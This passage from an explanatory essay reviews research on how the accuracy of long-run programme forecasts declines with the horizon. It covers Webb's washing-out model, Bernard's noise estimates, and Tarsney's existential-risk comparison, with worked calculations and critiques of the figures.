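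The first of the two questions in Bernard's proposal was how accuracy declines as people forecast further ahead. The paper's abstract describes long-run forecasting as "extremely difficult" but gives no rate of decline. Bernard's estimates of how error grows with the horizon come from his later statistical work for Rethink Priorities. Simply comparing short-run and long-run errors could mislead, because the effects of many programmes fade. In Uganda, people who received cash grants were ahead of the control group at first, but the control group had caught up by year nine. Anyone who predicted no effect at year nine would have been about right without knowing anything about Uganda. Other programmes have lasting effects. In *Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues found large gains in local public goods and market activity in Sierra Leone 11 years after a village development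 programme began. A forecaster has to tell the two kinds of programme apart, and the average error doesn't show whether anyone can.

### Other forecasts of research results

Larger studies of shorter-run forecasts mostly support these findings. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts on the platform where Bernard found his academics. They covered all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, probably including his, and had results for 66. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other forecasters. Some people did well in study after study, which suggests that forecasting treatment effects is partly a general skill. This fits the success of Bernard's experienced forecasters, who had practised on elections and wars. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to people with good records and shrinking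 forecasts to correct for optimism. The surrogate index underestimates effects on average, so shrinking its estimates would make that bias worse.

Experts often struggle to beat simple rules on other questions too. According to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists did no better than simple models, and often did worse, partly because they overestimated how well behavioural interventions work. In two tournaments reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, social scientists made monthly forecasts for a year and were on average no more accurate than the general public or simple statistical methods such as historical averages. These forecasts were about society at large, where knowing about experiments may help less than it did in Bernard's study, in which the academics clearly beat lay people.

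Language models have now beaten simple benchmarks, which Bernard's participants could not do consistently. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021 on 862 effects from 21 papers, compared with 0.040 for predicting zero every time and 0.035 for using the average effect in the other papers. The models' ranges were also about the right width, with roughly 80% of the results falling inside the ranges meant to contain 80% of them. When a model gave a wider range, the effect was usually harder to predict, whereas people's confidence had been a poor guide to their accuracy.

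After a correction for chance variation in the trial results, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.12 standard deviations. The surrogate index's was about 0.10, but it used each trial's early results, while the language model had only the researchers' plans. The two sets of trials are too different for a fair comparison, and the language model's results weren't broken down by how many years ahead the forecasts were. Bernard's old trials can't easily be used to test how a language model's accuracy changes with the time horizon, because many of their results are already public and may be in the model's training data. That test would require forecasts for trials whose late surveys have not come out yet.

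### Which trials have long follow-ups

Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up only when a programme's early effects were significant and they expect them to last. The long-run effects of these programmes are probably easier to predict than most, since a large early effect gives the forecaster more information. Bernard and colleagues think their results may therefore make the surrogate index look better than it would on a typical programme, and may understate how much faster its bias grows at longer horizons. The same selection probably affects the seven trials in the human study.

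The surrogate index might be more accurate in trials designed with it in mind, which these were not. Researchers could ask early on about confidence, friendships and anything else that might carry the effect into adulthood, and so close some of the gaps that seem to have caused the underestimates.

Better surveys wouldn't help with forecasting catastrophes. The nine trials cover outcomes such as income, schooling, marriage and depression, which vary from person to person and which researchers can measure in thousands of people. To predict a programme's effect on the risk of nuclear war, the surrogate index would need data linking early signs to later wars across many comparable cases, and no such cases exist. People can still make these forecasts without that data, but the early scores from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. Skill at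 predicting the effects of cash grants is even less closely related to forecasting catastrophes.

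## How much weight a long-run prediction should get

Suppose we calculate that a programme will do as much good in 2500 as in 2030. We should trust the figure for 2500 less, and Bernard wanted to know how much less. In the Rethink Priorities report, he combined his data on forecast error with a model of when the unpredictability of long-run effects outweighs their size, taken from Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021).

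### Webb's model

Webb imagines an altruist who receives an estimate, or signal, of an action's benefit in each future year. The signal might come from the surrogate index or from a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It equals the true benefit plus a random error, which averages zero but tends to be larger for later years. The altruist also has a prior, her belief about the benefit before she saw the signal. She combines the two into a posterior, her belief afterwards. The noisier the signal, the closer her posterior stays to her prior. If a two-minute calculation and a well-run RCT gave the same estimate, she should change her mind more in response to the RCT.

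When the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the rule is

weight at *t* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise at *t*)

posterior mean = weight × signal + (1 − weight) × prior mean

The prior variance measures how widely she expects the benefits of actions to vary. If it equals the noise variance, the signal gets a weight of one half. A signal of 1 then gives a posterior mean of 0.5 if the prior mean is zero, and 0.75 if the prior mean is 0.5.

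Bernard sets the prior mean at zero for every year, because an action picked at random seems as likely to do harm as good. He accepts that someone choosing from a list others have already screened should start higher. The choice of prior mean matters a great deal at long horizons, because the posterior approaches it as the weight on the signal falls. With a prior mean of 0.01 a year, the expected benefits over a billion years come to at least 10 million for any positive signal, however noisy. Long-run effects can wash out only if, before looking at the evidence, we expect roughly zero net benefit from the action in the distant future.

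### Bernard's estimates

To measure the noise, Bernard used eight of the nine trials from the surrogate index study, with horizons of up to 20 years. He removed the average bias by adding 0.047 standard deviations to every forecast, then estimated how fast the squared error grew with the horizon. It rose by 0.0009 a year with question fixed effects (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031) and by 0.0026 a year without them. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no rise at all, in which case a forecast for the year 3000 would deserve as much weight as one for next year.

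With the mean squared error rising by 0.0009 a year, its square root would take about 46 years to reach 0.2, the conventional figure for a small effect. Bernard gives 231 years, but that is the time the mean squared error itself would take to reach 0.2, and an effect size should be compared with the square root.

Bernard set the prior variance to 0.054, the variance of the long-run effects in the trials (a standard deviation of about 0.23). He then assumed that noise keeps rising at the same rate forever, which he calls a "heroic" assumption. The table shows how many years it takes for a signal's weight to fall to each level.

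| How noise grows | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 a year (fixed effects) | 561 | 6,168 | 62,233 | 622,886 |
| 0.0031 a year (top of that interval) | 158 | 1,735 | 17,507 | 175,218 |
| 0.0026 a year (no fixed effects) | 187 | 2,047 | 20,651 | 206,690 |
| 0.0058 a year (top of that interval) | 84 | 923 | 9,307 | 93,144 |
| Faster than linearly (exponent 3/2) | 68 | 337 | 1,571 | 7,294 |
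| Slower than linearly (exponent 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 | 15.5 million | 491 million |

The first figure is easy to check, because the weight is 10% when the noise is nine times the prior variance, or 0.486. Noise that grows by 0.0009 a year reaches that level in 540 years. Bernard's figure of 231 years implies that the slope before rounding was about 0.00087, which gives 561 years. The report's introduction gives 1,600 years for the 10% point and 18,000 for the 1% point, but those figures don't fit the inputs and may be left over from an earlier draft.

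The formula gives too much weight to short-run forecasts. It starts the noise at zero, so a one-year forecast gets a weight of 98%. In the trials, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, a variance of about 0.018, and the fitted line doesn't reach that level until year 20. Adding 0.018 to the noise at every horizon cuts the weight of a one-year forecast to about 74%, but the weight falls to 10% only about 20 years sooner.

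### Extrapolating beyond 20 years

In the last two rows of the table, noise grows as 0.00087 × *t* raised to a power. Bernard chose the powers because he had too little data to estimate them, and he regards these rows as a robustness check. But his method exaggerates the difference between the two rows. The curves are equal at year one, so by year 20 the steep one has 12 times as much noise as the shallow one. Over those 20 years, the steep curve rises by an average of almost 0.004 a year, above the top of Bernard's interval. If the curves are instead set equal at year 20, where the data end, the weight reaches 10% after about 185 years on the steep curve and 2,970 on the shallow one.

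We can't tell from the trials which of these curves is right. At year ten, both are within 0.003 of the straight line, which is less than the standard error of Bernard's slope over ten years (0.011). But by year 1,000, the steep curve has 26 times as much noise as the shallow one.

The exponent matters even more when one adds up the benefits over time. Bernard gives no totals, but the next table shows those that follow from his formula, using his original curves and a signal of 1 every year.

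| Exponent | First 100 years | First 1,000 years | First billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 83 | 538 | 185,000 |
| 1 (linear) | 60 | 177 | 1,030 |
| 3/2 | 26 | 34 | 38 |
| No discount for noise | 100 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

With linear noise, the total grows without limit, but very slowly. Making the future ten times longer adds only about 144 to it. A programme that lasts a century would have to do about 17 times as much good each year to match one that lasts a billion years, compared with ten million times as much without the discount.

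With an exponent of 3/2, the total never passes about 38, and two-thirds of it comes in the first century. As Webb notes, an action that seems to have benefits forever can have a finite expected value, so it can be worth less than one with only short-run benefits. For a constant signal, the expected value is finite whenever the exponent is above 1. Bernard's estimate assumes an exponent of exactly 1, and we can't tell from his data whether the true one is slightly higher or lower.

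The total also depends on whether the benefit grows over time. If it grows in proportion to time, even a noise exponent of 3/2 gives an infinite total. If it grows with the cube of time, the total is finite only if the noise exponent exceeds 4. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar comparison with exponential rates. If the stakes grow by 3% a year and forecasting skill fades by 2%, an effect 100 years away counts for 2.7 times as much as one today. If skill fades by 5%, it counts for only 0.14 times as much. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured either over a century.

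### Whether the prior should change over time

The weight a prediction should get depends on the ratio of noise to prior variance. Bernard keeps the prior variance constant for simplicity, though he thinks it probably rises with the forecast's horizon, since we may be less sure what an action will do in the distant future than next year. If it rose in proportion to the noise, the weight would not fall as the horizon grew.

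Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Rethink Priorities report, argued that the prior variance should fall as the horizon lengthens. Without any other information, he would expect his actions to have a much greater effect in ten years than in ten million. He suspected that the weight on the prediction would then drop to 10% in less than 100 years. For that to happen on Bernard's preferred slope, the prior variance would have to fall from 0.054 to below about 0.01 within a century, so the typical size of an effect would shrink by more than half.

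Bernard replied that working out better priors would be valuable, but he was unsure whether this was a "crucial consideration". The choice of prior seems crucial to measuring the value of the far future, because it can reverse the result, and the right prior probably depends on the action. Grilo's view suits a cash grant, since the recipients eventually die and other families may catch up, but it suits preventing human extinction much less well, because the difference between an inhabited planet and an empty one needn't shrink with time.

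A constant prior also fits badly with a growing signal. With a standard deviation of 0.23, a benefit of 1 is more than four standard deviations from zero. If benefits grow with the cube of time, they soon reach sizes that the altruist considered practically impossible. Someone who takes such growth seriously should have a prior that widens over time.

### Fat tails and priors with two peaks

Bernard uses bell curves because they make the mathematics easy, and he acknowledges that real effects often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve implies. The basic result also holds for some other distributions. In *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, Vaeth (2025) proves that a less precise signal moves the posterior mean closer to the prior mean whenever the prior is symmetric and log-concave and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Log-concave priors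 have one peak and no fat tails, so the proof doesn't cover the fat-tailed effects Bernard mentions.

The altruist should largely ignore an extreme signal if the noise has much fatter tails than the prior, since the signal is probably a mistake, but she should take it much more seriously if the prior has the fatter tails. Bernard adds that it matters whether the tail is fat on the harmful side as well as the beneficial one.

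Grilo suggested using lognormal distributions, which have a fat tail on the positive side, and applying Bernard's weights to the logarithm of the benefit. Bernard accepted the point. Using logarithms can make the discount much larger. Suppose the prior's median is 1, the signal is a million, and the weight on the signal is 10%. The posterior median is then a million to the power of 0.1, or about 4. But a lognormal benefit cannot be negative, so this version leaves out the possibility that an action does harm.

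Bernard also mentions people who think AI will go either really well or really badly. Their priors may have two peaks, in which case a noisy signal can move the posterior mean beyond the signal. Suppose an AI policy will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, with equal odds, and a signal of +1 has a noise variance of 10. The signal is closer to +10 than to −10, so it raises the probability of the good outcome to 88% and the posterior mean to 7.6. The posterior mean falls below the signal's value of 1 only when the noise variance exceeds about 100. For actions like this, Bernard's table could be wrong even if he had measured the noise perfectly.

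### Existential risk and lasting states

Much longtermist work aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The hope is to get through a dangerous period and reach a state in which the risk stays low. Bernard recognises that a model of this kind of work might look more like the one in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, where Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life. The other makes it slightly more likely that civilisation survives the next thousand years. The expected long-run value of the second is

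*p* × the sum over all later years of (value in year *t* × *e*^(−*rt*))

Here *p* is the increase in the probability of survival, and *r* is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference the money made. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money saved, or another civilisation might have arisen anyway. The term *e*^(−*rt*) is the probability that no such event has happened by year *t*, where year 0 is a thousand years from now.

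Tarsney deliberately sets *p* low. He supposes that humanity could raise the probability of survival by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people settle other stars, the value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time, and the second option is better as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If people stay in the solar system, *r* has to be below one event every 83 million years. But with a *p* of 10⁻¹⁰ and a future civilisation worth 100 times as much each year as today's, one event every 170 years or so is rare enough for the second option to be better.

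Tarsney also argues that we should average over our uncertainty about *r* instead of choosing one value, which strengthens the longtermist's case. In his space-settlement model, an *r* of one in a million makes the second option worth 47 million times as much as the health programme. Someone who gives that rate a one-in-a-million chance of being right should value the second option at about 47 times as much as the programme, even if it is worth nothing at any other rate. Tarsney calls this reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs "Pascalian", and he leaves open whether we should accept it.

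Bernard replies that his own model can still represent such work, because the benefit in each future year is the difference between the world with the work and the world without it, and those yearly differences form a stream of value. He adds that the parameters of a model like Tarsney's would be much harder to estimate. His reply defends the formula, but not the use of a slope of 0.0009 a year for this work. That slope comes from the effects of programmes such as deworming and cash grants, which can fade for many reasons. If someone prevents extinction in 2040, the value of that in 2500 depends mainly on whether humanity survives until then and how well people live, and the trials provide no evidence about either.

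### Using the results to set priorities

Rethink Priorities published Bernard's report while preparing a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Some of the model's estimates depend on projections several billion years ahead. Bernard advised readers to treat the results as signals and to give the long-run ones less weight than the short-run ones. Users can see how much the results vary with their inputs, but not how likely the whole model is to be wrong, which may be the larger problem for the far future. He also warned against counting a prior twice. If someone's prior beliefs have already shaped the model's estimate, the estimate is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

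This is good advice even without the figure of 561 years. The answer changes too much with the exponent and the prior to justify multiplying an estimate for the year 2587 by exactly 10%.

Bernard also suggested using the method to forecast inputs to AI risk, such as computing power, spending and scores on capability tests. These have regular data, and forecasting them doesn't require assuming that stable states will last into the far future. *When Decay Meets Stakes* similarly proposes comparing 2015 forecasts of AI test scores with the 2025 results. Such a study could show how fast these forecasts lose accuracy, which would be useful to anyone planning AI policy. But these are state forecasts, so they wouldn't show whether a particular policy or research grant makes AI safer. Test scores also can't go above 100%, so the error in forecasting them can't keep growing linearly.

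In his reply to Grilo, Bernard wrote that our ability to predict long-run effects had been an important crux for him, but that it generally seemed to matter more to people who lean towards short-run priorities than to longtermists. He didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that people often doubt longtermism because they think the far future is unpredictable, so evidence that forecasts lose accuracy slowly could change their minds. A longtermist whose argument relies on lasting states can accept that most effects fade and still think that a few do not.

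The case for work on AI risk involves predicting both that the work will lower the risk soon and that the benefit will last. The second prediction isn't always necessary. If preventing extinction gives each of eight billion people another 30 years of healthy life, the figure Tarsney uses for each life saved, the total is 240 billion years. Spending $1 million on AI risk then does more good than spending it on his health programme if it cuts the risk of extinction within the next few years by more than about one in 24 million.

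Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. If returns don't increase with spending, $1 million cuts it by at least one in ten million. Even if we count only people alive today, that reduction is worth 24,000 years of healthy life, more than twice as much as the health programme. With Tarsney's own *p*, the same calculation gives less than two days of healthy life, and the case for reducing extinction risk then depends almost entirely on the benefit lasting for thousands or millions of years.
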